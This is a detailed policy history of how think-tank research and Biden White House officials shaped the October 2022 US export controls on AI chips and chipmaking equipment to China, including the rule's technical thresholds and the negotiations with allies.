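As an institution, RAND seems to have contributed little to the October 2022 controls. It does not appear to have published a major study of AI chip controls before then, and neither Matheny nor Khan cited its work in testimony to Congress. Matheny became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022, three months before the announcement and after Biden had approved the policy. Whatever he contributed to the controls, he did so mainly at CSET, on the AI Commission and in the White House.

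RAND's work on AI expanded after he arrived, helped by the Open Philanthropy grants that began in 2023. RAND also reportedly played a role in President Biden's executive order on AI that year.

In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), RAND's Gabriel Kulp and colleagues looked for ways to build limits into AI chips. One design would disable a chip unless its owner kept renewing a digital licence. Another would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so a buyer could not combine thousands of them into a supercomputer. Such features might let the government approve exports it would otherwise refuse.

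RAND also studied the theft of AI models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, listed 38 ways an attacker could steal or misuse a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. It also proposed five levels of security for AI companies. Such theft would weaken any policy based on computing power, because a rival that copied the weights could use the model without the chips needed to train it. The rival would still need some chips to run it.

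RAND researchers also studied later controls on compute, including the AI Diffusion Rule, which Lennart Heim analysed in January 2025.

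## How did the proposals become government policy?

In 2021, several people who had proposed chip controls at CSET and the AI Commission took jobs in the White House and began turning their proposals into rules. They started with chipmaking machines and later added AI chips. President Biden had approved the plan by early 2022, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a reconstruction based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Many spoke anonymously, and several of the named officials had helped make the policy and still defend it.

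### From the think tank to the White House

The Wire China names five people who joined the National Security Council, whose staff coordinate foreign and defence policy for the president, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. Matheny, Buchanan, Khan and Tarun Chhabra, a lawyer and former speechwriter, came from CSET, and McGuire came from the AI Commission.

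| Person | Earlier role | Main posts under Biden | Later job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET and member of the AI Commission | Led technology and national security policy at both White House offices | President of RAND |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow at CSET | Senior director, then coordinator, for technology and national security at the National Security Council | Head of national security policy at Anthropic |
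| Saif Khan | Research fellow at CSET | Director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, then adviser to the commerce secretary | Fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank |
| Ben Buchanan | Researcher at CSET | Science office and National Security Council, then White House special adviser on AI | Professor at Johns Hopkins University |
| Chris McGuire | Research director of the AI Commission | Deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council | Fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations |

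Several unnamed former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the controls and won the cooperation of the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. A former Commerce official, also unnamed, said Chhabra's team used existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

In *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a 2025 ChinaTalk podcast interview, Chhabra said it mattered that some White House staff worked only on technology competition with China, because officials with trade and diplomatic interests would otherwise have met no opposition. He also credited Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, with starting the effort. Chhabra has a personal stake in the controls' reputation, and his employer, Anthropic, publicly supports strict limits on chip sales to China.

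### First the machines, then the chips

Between the November 2020 election and Biden's inauguration in January 2021, his future White House staff received instructions to prepare controls on chipmaking equipment. The AI Commission published its final report in March 2021, too late to have started this work. Khan and Flynn's paper on the equipment was already public, and the first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced machines.

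Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the plan. His staff then extended it to AI chips and used the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from supplying them to China instead. The extension to chips departed from CSET's published advice, which was to deny China chipmaking machines but keep selling it chips for peaceful uses.

Sullivan's staff had probably taken this step by the end of 2021. Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party that year, while Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked why the United States should not use the foreign direct product rule against Russia if it was planning to use it against China. The United States applied the rule to Russia immediately after the invasion in February 2022.

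The officials were in a hurry because Nvidia was preparing to begin full production of the H100, and they wanted the controls in place before Chinese companies could buy it. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) also call the approaching release of better chips a key factor in the timing. Martijn Rasser ran the technology programme at CNAS, and Kevin Wolf had overseen export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama.

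Rasser and Wolf also answer the objection that the United States should have waited. The computation needed to train a model was doubling about every ten months, so controlling chips might have given the country more leverage later. They reply that China was hiding more of its progress, which made forecasting harder, and that the rising cost gave researchers a strong incentive to find methods that need less computation. The second point is a good reason not to wait, but it also suggests that chip controls would become less effective over time.

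### What Biden approved, and when

The Wire China does not attribute its date for Biden's approval to any particular official. An earlier reconstruction by The New York Times, which the NZ Herald reprinted in October 2022, gives no date. It too draws on about two dozen interviews, most of them anonymous. It reports that officials debated for months how to slow China's military technology and described an "aggressive plan" to American executives in the spring of 2022.

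The two accounts are compatible if Biden approved the general approach over the winter and his officials settled the details afterwards. They differ more on how the war in Ukraine affected the plan. The Times reports that the plan gained momentum in 2022 as the government tested economic weapons on Russia, while in the Christmas party story the China plan came first and gave Sullivan the idea for Russia. Both could be true, since officials could have designed the measure for China, used it first on Russia and been encouraged by the results. But the Christmas party story comes from two unnamed people who recalled it years later.

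Biden told his staff to keep the chip controls narrow. Former officials remember him urging them to "use a scalpel" and "be surgical", and Sullivan spoke of a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said the aim was to leave out chips for uses such as gaming. But according to four people who knew of his instructions, Biden told his team to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China.

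### Alan Estevez and the Commerce Department

The White House designed the policy, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had to write and enforce the rules. Alan Estevez took over the bureau in April 2022. According to The Wire China, Biden had already approved the controls by then, so Estevez is unlikely to have originated them. He had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, where he ran logistics and was second in charge of buying weapons. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo recruited him in a video call that she refused to end until he accepted.

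Three weeks after the announcement, Estevez defended the rule in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), a public event hosted by Rasser. Estevez said Raimondo had chosen him partly because he approached export controls from a security perspective. He said that "we do not balance trade with national security" and that he had his superiors' support to act regardless of the commercial impact. He did look at whether foreign companies already sold the same product, because if they did, blocking an American company would achieve nothing.

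In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez defended his record and described a checklist that officials used for every major control. They asked what the control was meant to achieve, whether it was likely to work, whether they could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether they needed allies and how the target might retaliate.

In CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, a January 2025 interview, Estevez also admitted that "we didn't get the parameter exactly right" in the 2022 chip rule. The mistake had let Nvidia sell China the A800, its modified A100. Estevez said that almost nobody on his team had ever made a semiconductor. The AI Commission had warned in 2021 that the department lacked technical staff. The department later gained people with chipmaking experience through the office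 that managed subsidies for American chip factories, and Estevez consulted chipmakers and AI companies before the 2023 revision.

Estevez also told CSIS that he spent Sunday afternoons on the phone with Sullivan and Raimondo discussing the technical limits in export rules, and that he wondered whether Sullivan should be doing something else. He did not say which rules they discussed, but the calls show how closely the White House supervised his bureau.

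The clearest reported clash between the Commerce Department and the White House came in 2023, when the rule was revised. Four former officials told The Wire China that officials argued for months over which chips Nvidia could sell to China. According to one person, the Commerce Department wanted to allow a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and the White House and the departments of Defense, Energy and State rejected the idea. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo supported other parts of the revision, including its extension to Chinese companies' facilities abroad.

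Raimondo's doubts became public in December 2024, when she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". Estevez thinks she meant only that controls work for a limited time. Raimondo also pressed Japan and the Netherlands hard to tighten their rules, so she did not simply oppose the controls. There is much less evidence that her department resisted the original rule in 2022.

### Pelosi's visit and the letters to Nvidia

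On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In response, China sent almost 200 aircraft and more than a dozen warships towards the island within a week, and fired missiles into the surrounding waters.

A former official told The Wire China that China's reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls and made work already under way more urgent, but that the controls were not a direct response to the exercises. Other evidence supports this. Officials had described the plan to executives months earlier, and the H100 was about to go on sale, so the crisis affected the timing at most.

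On 26 August, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. The requirement took effect immediately and also covered computers containing the chips, according to Nvidia's securities filing, quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). AMD also faced new restrictions.

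The government did this with an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it without a published rule. This allowed the government to stop sales of the H100 while it was still finishing the full rule. The power the bureau used applies when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a military user or serve a military purpose. *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022), from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, explains that the bureau rarely uses such letters.

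The public learned of the restriction only because Nvidia had to tell its investors. McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that the company warned it could lose up to $400 million in sales. Allen recalls in his CSIS report that the partial disclosure caused confusion and that the administration faced weeks of criticism before it published the rest of the policy.

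Accounts differ on how much warning companies had. Estevez told the CNAS audience that most of the rule was "not complete shock to industry", which fits the report of briefings that spring. But The Wire China reports that the controls caught Nvidia off guard and that alarmed companies and allies flooded the White House with calls once the rule was out. Officials may have consulted toolmakers more than chip designers, since the original plan concerned the toolmakers' machines. Estevez admitted that the ban on Americans helping advanced Chinese factories had surprised many people. He said he wanted it to reach decision-makers and production engineers, not "the billing clerk".

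### Sullivan's speech of 16 September

The administration publicly explained its new goal before it released the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* on 16 September, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

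Sullivan was speaking at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the AI Commission's work. His goal was more ambitious than the lead of at least two generations that the Commission had recommended.

Most of Sullivan's speech was about subjects other than export controls, including research funding, immigration by scientists, cybersecurity and alliances. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the most important fields. In the few paragraphs on export controls, he said that restrictions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that besides being a preventive tool, controls could harm an adversary and gradually weaken its forces.

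Chhabra later defended the new goal by telling ChinaTalk that Western governments had not aimed to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind during the Cold War. In his view, the policy of keeping a two-generation lead became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no major rival planning to fight it, and made little sense once China became such a rival.

Sullivan also promised that industry would be able to give its views "at the right time". Three weeks later the government issued a rule that took effect before the public comment period ended.

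### Acting before the allies agreed

American officials had been discussing limits on chipmaking equipment with the Dutch and Japanese governments since Biden's inauguration, according to Rasser and Wolf. They also spoke to South Korea, Israel and Britain, according to the New York Times account in the NZ Herald. By October 2022 none of these governments had publicly agreed to join. Khan had advised the countries that produce chips and chipmaking machines to act together or not at all, but the administration went ahead alone.

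The Dutch government disagreed with the United States about where to set the limit. It already blocked sales of EUV machines to China, and it was willing to stop exports to military users. But the United States now wanted to restrict machines for making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, including types that no international agreement covered. Rasser and Wolf think the Dutch saw the military threat as too indirect, because most such chips go into commercial products.

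The Netherlands also had money at stake. ASM International, a Dutch toolmaker, earned about 16 percent of its revenue in China and expected its sales there to fall by 40 percent because of the American rule alone. ASML earned nearly 15 percent of its revenue in China. Japan was more sympathetic, but had no reason to act before the Dutch did.

Estevez said allies had kept asking the United States to show it had "skin in the game", and he called the October rule a "down payment". The rule restricted about eleven kinds of machine that only American companies made. Estevez acknowledged that ASML or Tokyo Electron could eventually develop substitutes, but he expected to reach an agreement first. Rasser and Wolf thought Tokyo Electron and ASM International could produce substitutes within months.

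American toolmakers had the same worry. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research complained that the controls made it harder to compete with foreign companies, and hired a well-known lobbyist's firm to press their case. An agreement with the allies would limit this disadvantage.

Negotiations sped up after October. In January 2023 Biden met the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers within days of each other. That month Sullivan also hosted his counterparts from the two countries separately at Blair House, the government's guest house. He gave them three arrows stitched onto white fabric, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of the month both countries had agreed to adopt their own controls.

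Chhabra told ChinaTalk that in technology diplomacy generally, moving first can show allies that the United States is serious. The order of events in this case fits this, but the talks had already gone on for two years, and pressure probably mattered too. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing military AI. But he summed up the Japanese government's reasoning as "we can accept this loss but we cannot accept conflict with the United States".

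Even after the agreement, the three governments continued to disagree about which machines and Chinese companies to restrict, and The Wire China found the American rules stricter on both points. Estevez disputes this and says the negotiators achieved "close to parity". The clearest difference is that American companies cannot service machines in advanced Chinese factories, while Dutch and Japanese companies can still do routine maintenance. Estevez considered it more important to stop major repairs, which he says the allies agreed to control.

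## How far did the October 2022 rule follow the proposals?

The October 2022 rule followed the think tanks' advice closely on chip factories but departed from it on sales of AI chips. It cut off American supplies to advanced Chinese factories at about the limit the AI Commission had recommended. But CSET and the Commission had both wanted American companies to keep selling AI chips to ordinary Chinese businesses, and the rule in effect banned sales of the best ones to anyone in China. The United States also acted before its allies had agreed to join, which CSET had advised against.

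### The test for AI chips

The October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set two limits for AI chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it reached both.

The first limit, on calculating speed, is 4,800. The exporter multiplies the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Length is included because a chip can do more operations a second on shorter numbers, so a simple count would overstate the capability of chips that do low-precision arithmetic. A chip reaches the limit if it does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

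The second limit is on how fast the chip exchanges data with chips other than its working memory. It is 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions.

Nvidia's specifications for the A100 list 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying either number of trillions by the bit length gives 4,992. Nvidia also advertised speeds twice as high for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip, but the bureau left those speeds out of the calculation. The A100's links to other Nvidia chips carry 600 gigabytes a second. The chip was therefore 4 percent over the first limit and exactly at the second, which suggests that officials chose the limits to catch it.

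| | Limit | A100 | A800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trillions of operations a second × bits | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Connection speed in gigabytes a second | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Licence needed for China | If the chip reaches both limits | Yes | No |

To make the A800, Nvidia cut the connection speed by a third and left the calculating speed unchanged. Slowing the calculations by about 4 percent would have worked just as well. According to Rasser and Wolf, two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Biren, did this when they announced slower versions of chips they were developing.

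The bureau had anticipated that a chipmaker might disable links that a buyer could switch back on, so the limit also covered chips that someone could program to reach 600 gigabytes a second. But a permanently slower chip was legal until the bureau replaced the test a year later. Officials said the new test would cover Nvidia's A800, Export Compliance Daily reported.

### Supercomputers

The rule also required a licence for the A800, and for much weaker chips, if the seller knew that they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of 400 server racks. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

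According to Nvidia's specifications, roughly 5,000 to 10,000 A800s would reach the 64-bit limit, depending on which of the chip's circuits are counted. Meta's machine had 16,000 graphics processors. On paper, a Chinese company could buy A800s freely until it was building a cluster on Meta's scale, when its suppliers would need a licence. This control depended in practice on what the supplier knew, and the bureau expected it to produce only five extra licence applications a year.

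### Factories and their machines

The rule covers Chinese factories that make any of three kinds of advanced chip:

- Logic chips, which do calculations, if they have non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors or belong to the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or a newer one.
- NAND memory, which keeps data when the power is off, if it has 128 layers or more.
- DRAM, a computer's short-term working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features of the circuit.

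If a factory makes any of these, an exporter needs a licence for every American product used in chipmaking there, even products that aren't on a control list. An exporter who does not know what a factory makes still needs a licence for listed chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology.

The AI Commission had proposed a limit of 16 nanometres, and Khan had included it among the four limits he compared. The rule's use of the same limit is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because anyone who wanted to keep China out of advanced chipmaking would probably have chosen it. At about 16 nanometres, most manufacturers switch from flat transistors to three-dimensional ones, called FinFETs, because they cannot otherwise keep fitting more transistors on a chip.

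The rule's limits on memory chips went beyond the proposals, which had focused on logic chips. The rule was also harsher on existing factories than the Commission's talk of slowing a competitor had suggested. SMIC had only just begun mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel. Gregory Allen of CSIS concluded that the government was trying to shut down that production line and the most advanced factories of YMTC, a Chinese maker of NAND memory.

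The rule's new list of restricted machines looks quite different from what CSET and the Commission had asked for. Both had put lithography first. All eleven entries on the list are for deposition machines, which lay down thin films of metals such as cobalt and tungsten. The United States was acting alone, and the lithography machines came from the Netherlands and Japan.

Another provision, concerning China's own toolmakers, requires a licence to export any American product that will help develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, whatever generation of chips the equipment is for. CNAS had recommended deeper controls on equipment and its components, but together with allies. Rasser and Wolf pointed out that without the allies, a Chinese toolmaker could still buy foreign-made parts from outside the United States. They also noted that the provision covered some exports of American technology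 to China for making equipment that non-Chinese companies would use elsewhere.

### Americans abroad and goods made abroad

From 12 October 2022, American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to ship foreign-made goods to an advanced Chinese chip factory, to help someone else ship them, or to service them there. None of Khan's 13 options resembles this measure.

The legal basis for the rule's restrictions on Americans was a stretch. The 2018 export control law lets the government restrict what Americans do in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence, but it does not mention commercial chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons, and that China's policy of combining its civilian and military industries made it hard to tell which chips would. Americans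 therefore need a licence even when the chips' end use is unknown.

Rasser and Wolf called the measure a "quiet masterstroke" because it affected production lines that were already running. ASML and Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, took American staff off the work shortly after the announcement. Rasser and Wolf doubted that allied governments would be willing to use their own weapons laws in the same way.

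The bureau also extended the foreign direct product rule in three ways. The first extension covers AI chips above the two limits, and computers containing them, bound for China. The second covers goods for Chinese supercomputers. The third covers sales to 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List, and applies to chips of any speed. The 28 include seven national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology, the chip designer Phytium and the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii.

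One clause covers exports from China. A Chinese company that uses American software to design an AI chip above the limits needs an American licence to send the design to a foreign factory.

### The rule beside the proposals

The table compares the main proposals with what the government had done by October 2022.

| Subject | CSET | AI Commission | Government action by October 2022 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
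| Equipment | Deny advanced machines, starting with lithography | Deny advanced lithography machines | Denied American deposition machines, and all American supplies to advanced factories | Adopted and extended, but without foreign lithography machines |
| Chips | Sell for peaceful commercial use and refuse dangerous buyers | Sell, with promises from buyers and reports from sellers | Presumption of denial for the best AI chips, for every buyer in China | Replaced with a much stricter measure |
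| Cloud access | License large rentals of restricted chips | No export proposal | No general limit on renting | Dropped |
| Allies | Act together | Coordinate with the Netherlands and Japan | Consulted allies, then began alone | Postponed |
| Subsidies | Fund American factories and research | Fund American factories | CHIPS and Science Act, two months before the rule | Adopted in a separate law |
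| Talent | Ease immigration and the rules on foreign engineers in America | Ease immigration for skilled scientists | Exempted foreign engineers in America from the new item-based licences | Partly adopted |

Export law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the United States as an export to that engineer's country. Khan had wanted the government to revise this policy so that it would not drive engineers to foreign competitors. The October 2022 rule exempts technology under its new controls from this policy, which fits his advice, but the exemption does not cover earlier controls or address visas.

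The subsidies came closest to what the think tanks wanted, but many others wanted them too. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* reports that, of the $52.7 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act, $39 billion is for manufacturing incentives and $13.2 billion is for research and training. The rule itself contains none of the compensation for toolmakers that Khan had proposed.

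Two months after the announcement, Rasser and Wolf confirmed that neither the United States nor its allies stopped companies from renting advanced cloud computing to Chinese customers, unless the provider knew the computing was specifically for weapons of mass destruction. Allen warned that a Chinese cloud company could legally buy restricted chips for a data centre in India, then smuggle some of them into China.

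### The break with CSET's advice on chips

Khan's 2021 brief advised the United States and its allies to "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses". CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* likewise recommended working with South Korea and Taiwan on targeted controls against harmful uses of advanced chips.

The controls on supercomputers and on the 28 organisations fit that advice because they single out dangerous uses and users, but the general limit on AI chips does not. An online retailer training a model to recommend products and an American company with a data centre in China both faced the same presumption of denial as a weapons laboratory.

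The bureau justified the limit on AI chips by citing China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance. Allen's reason for covering every buyer was that the targeted restriction on Intel's processors in 2015 had not kept them from the Chinese military. Rasser and Wolf describe a broader rationale, in which officials had come to see China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers as a security risk regardless of who used them.

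The departure affected little trade at first. Nvidia expected to lose sales worth a tiny fraction of Chinese spending on American and allied chips, and the United States still permitted most chip exports. But Allen expected the administration to keep the limits constant while technology advanced. The ban would then cover more of the market every year, as ordinary products reached the speed of an A100.

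The decision to act alone also departed less from the proposals than it first appears. Khan's brief advised against unilateral controls "when alternative suppliers exist". Nvidia dominated AI chip sales in China, and the foreign direct product rule stopped other countries' factories from supplying a substitute. Officials also chose types of chipmaking machines that only American companies then made, though foreign substitutes might become available within months.

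The bureau called the new controls "unilateral" and promised to replace them if one of the international export control groups adopted controls of its own. Allen contrasted this with the controls on Russia earlier in 2022, which he thought had succeeded largely because every major chip-producing country except China took part.

Khan and Flynn had wanted to keep selling chips to China to avoid creating a market for Chinese substitutes. The rule created that market but was also meant to stop anyone from supplying it, so whether the chip ban made sense depended on the controls on chip factories and chipmaking machines.

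### The argument over leverage

Within a month, CNAS circulated both a defence of the controls and an attack on them. The defence was a 13 December 2022 article by Rasser, who worked at CNAS, and Wolf, a non-resident fellow at CSET. People at both institutions were now supporting a policy that went beyond CSET's published advice.

"Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China" (*Foreign Policy*, 2023), which CNAS posted on 13 January, attacks the rule. It argues that the value of being able to deny China advanced chips is "growing exponentially". By using that power in 2022, it says, the United States gave up long-term influence over Chinese AI and gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips. The article recommends keeping China dependent on American technology and cutting off access when necessary. Khan and Flynn had made much the same case in 2020.

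Waiting to impose controls could make them more effective, because the computation used to train AI models was growing quickly. If it kept doubling every ten months, it would grow 64-fold in five years. A country cut off from chips then would have far more to lose than China had in 2022, and the chips it had already bought would soon be too few to keep up.

Rasser and Wolf had already answered this argument in December, when they doubted that the trend would last. They thought it might end with methods such as transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned on one task to learn another from less data. They added that a Chinese developer could use computing systems outside China. But a developer who can manage with fewer chips, or rent them abroad, also loses less from an embargo today.

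Their answer on Chinese independence is stronger. They accepted that the controls would make China try harder to become self-sufficient, but argued that it "cannot will its way to autarky". China had fallen well short of the production targets it set in 2015, and corruption had held back its chip industry. It lacked machines, components and experienced people, and the rest of the rule made all three harder to get. They were less confident about companies in allied countries, which might remove American parts from their products to escape the controls, and they called this a calculated risk.

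Allen had given the critics another reply in October. He thought they had judged the ban on chip sales without seeing the controls on machines, and that the government was "spending some of that power in order to invest in its future".

How much leverage the ban wasted depends on how well the controls on chipmaking machines work. If they work, China cannot make equivalent chips, and the United States can still bargain by offering to resume sales. If they fail completely, China will eventually stop needing American chips even if Nvidia keeps selling them. The ban does the most harm if the controls work only partly, so that Chinese factories can get enough machines to make passable chips and mainly need customers. That was a real possibility in January 2023, when Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China many of the machines it needed.

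CNAS (2023) had reached a similar conclusion on 6 January. It described the controls as a bet that harming China's technology now was worth more than keeping leverage for later. It judged the bet sound in the short term, because China could not replace American chip designs and chipmaking machines, but expected these chokepoints to weaken over time. It urged Washington to persuade partners in Europe and Asia to adopt similar controls.

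## Would the controls have come without the funded research and its fears about advanced AI?

Some controls on Chinese chipmaking would probably have come anyway, because the first Trump administration had already begun them. The ban on selling AI chips to China is much harder to imagine without a few White House officials, several of them from CSET. These officials thought early on that AI would become very powerful and that computing power would decide who led it. But there is little evidence that they acted out of fear of AI accidents, one of the concerns that had prompted Open Philanthropy to fund CSET.

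### The case that the research mattered

Jacob Davis, a writer for the socialist magazine Jacobin, has made the most direct claim that the movement behind CSET caused the controls. In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), he wrote that longtermists were "key players" in Biden's decision. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and many effective altruists who hold it worry about advanced AI. Davis relied on public information: CSET's papers, Matheny's and Khan's testimony to Congress, and the White House jobs they later took. In a later Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), he went further, writing that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

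Later interviews with officials support much of this. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said many of his colleagues had written about the policy in 2019 and 2020, so "the theory was worked out long before". A small group with strong views on computing power arrived at the White House in 2021, when most of the government was busy with the pandemic and Afghanistan. Buchanan said Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope".

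Gregory Allen judged CSET and the AI Commission to be the two most influential institutions outside government, which also supports Davis. But Allen was comparing them only with other outsiders, so they could still have mattered less than the officials who were already restricting Chinese companies.

Davis makes several errors that make the research look more decisive than it was. He dates the AI Commission's call for a two-generation lead to 2019, but it comes from the final report of March 2021. By then Biden's staff already had instructions to prepare controls on chipmaking equipment. He also names Kevin Wolf as one of the main advocates to emerge from CSET, but Wolf had run export controls under Obama and joined CSET only in February 2022, around the time Biden approved the plan.

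A more serious problem is Davis's claim that Congress heard testimony in favour of something much like the October rule. Matheny and Khan had asked Congress for controls on chipmaking equipment, and CSET had advised against a broad ban on chips. Davis also cites a passage in the rule about Chinese supercomputers that help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles as evidence of longtermist motives, but a defence official with no interest in longtermism could have written it.

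The overlap between authors and officials is weaker evidence that the research led to the controls than it looks, because most of these people would have been good candidates for the same jobs if CSET had never existed. Matheny had run IARPA and already had his seat on the AI Commission, Buchanan taught at Georgetown, and McGuire was a civil servant who came from the Commission. Sullivan was also looking for people like them. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, a November 2025 interview, he said he had expected the intersection of technology and national security to be "defining" and had created a new White House directorate for it.

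Khan is the clearest exception, because few others published anything as detailed as his CSET briefs. If the grant changed the policy through one person's research, that person was probably Khan.

*DeepSeek vs Deep State* (Davis, 2025) adds that Will Hunt, who had testified for CSET, and Emily Weinstein, another advocate of the controls, were senior advisers at the Commerce Department. This shows how far the network had spread by 2025, but not who worked at the department when it wrote the rule.

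### The controls that came first

The rival explanation starts with Huawei, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in May 2019. CSET was four months old at the time, so its research is very unlikely to have been the reason. Companies argued that goods they shipped from outside the United States were not American exports, and many kept selling to Huawei. Allen told The Wire China that the result was "a humbling experience" for the Trump administration.

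In 2020 the administration responded with the foreign direct product rule, which stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. That December it put SMIC on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. It had also pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China.

Biden's officials acknowledge that they built on the Trump administration's work. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan said the Trump administration "pioneered this kind of choke point technology restriction". In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire said Trump's officials had used the foreign direct product rule to cut one company off from chips, and his team then used it to cut a whole country off from certain types of chip.

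The narrow controls also created demand for broader ones. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that some of the assumptions behind the Huawei controls "didn't quite bear out". An official who had seen Huawei's suppliers get around the first restriction could want a rule that was harder to evade without holding any particular theory of AI.

News about Chinese weapons also gave reason for chip controls. In April 2021 The Washington Post reported that a Chinese military research centre was simulating hypersonic flight on a supercomputer. Phytium, a Chinese company, had designed the computer's chips with American software, and TSMC had made them. The same week, the Commerce Department put Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List.

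Congress had wanted new controls since its 2018 export control law. Both parties welcomed the October rule, and Republicans asked for more, according to The Wire China. The war in Ukraine and the crisis over Taiwan made strict measures easier to adopt in 2022, although officials were planning the controls before either began.

These precedents explain the tools and much of the political support, but not why the government denied a class of chip to every buyer in China, including businesses it did not accuse of anything.

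### What officials say moved them

Sullivan's 2025 account to The Cognitive Revolution is close to the military reasons the government gave in 2022. He said the "original impetus" was to avoid giving a competitor something it could turn into a military advantage, and that language models later changed how officials thought about what to restrict.

In his 2026 interview with The Wire China, Sullivan described AI as a larger factor from the start. He said his team was convinced "even in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT" that AI would transform "basically everything" and that computing power was central to it.

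McGuire describes the policy as a bet on scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. He told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that some of his colleagues were certain the pattern would continue, while he thought it a strong possibility. They could agree on the controls because they expected the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks whether or not it did. He had in mind the use of AI in cyberattacks, military logistics, battlefield decisions and AI-piloted weapons.

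Buchanan comes closest to naming artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In a 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, he said the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after it left office. But he told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". Officials had justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and he said everything in that justification was true.

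The account of Tarun Chhabra, a main architect of the policy, suggests that the government's public justification was true but incomplete. He told ChinaTalk that language models were "a big focus" in 2022, and that officials talked about nuclear modelling and weapons design because people found those easiest to understand. He said China did use such chips for weapons work, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. If Chhabra is right, the reason the government stressed in public was not the one that mattered most to him.

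All four men were speaking after the AI boom had made an early belief in the importance of computing power look wise, so they had a motive to claim they had held it. Buchanan has the best evidence that he did. His Foreign Affairs article "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong", published in the summer of 2020, urged the government to think less about data and more about computing power.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) attributes the Biden administration's chip policy partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses in the article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. The article also reports that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, but this came too late to explain the October rule.

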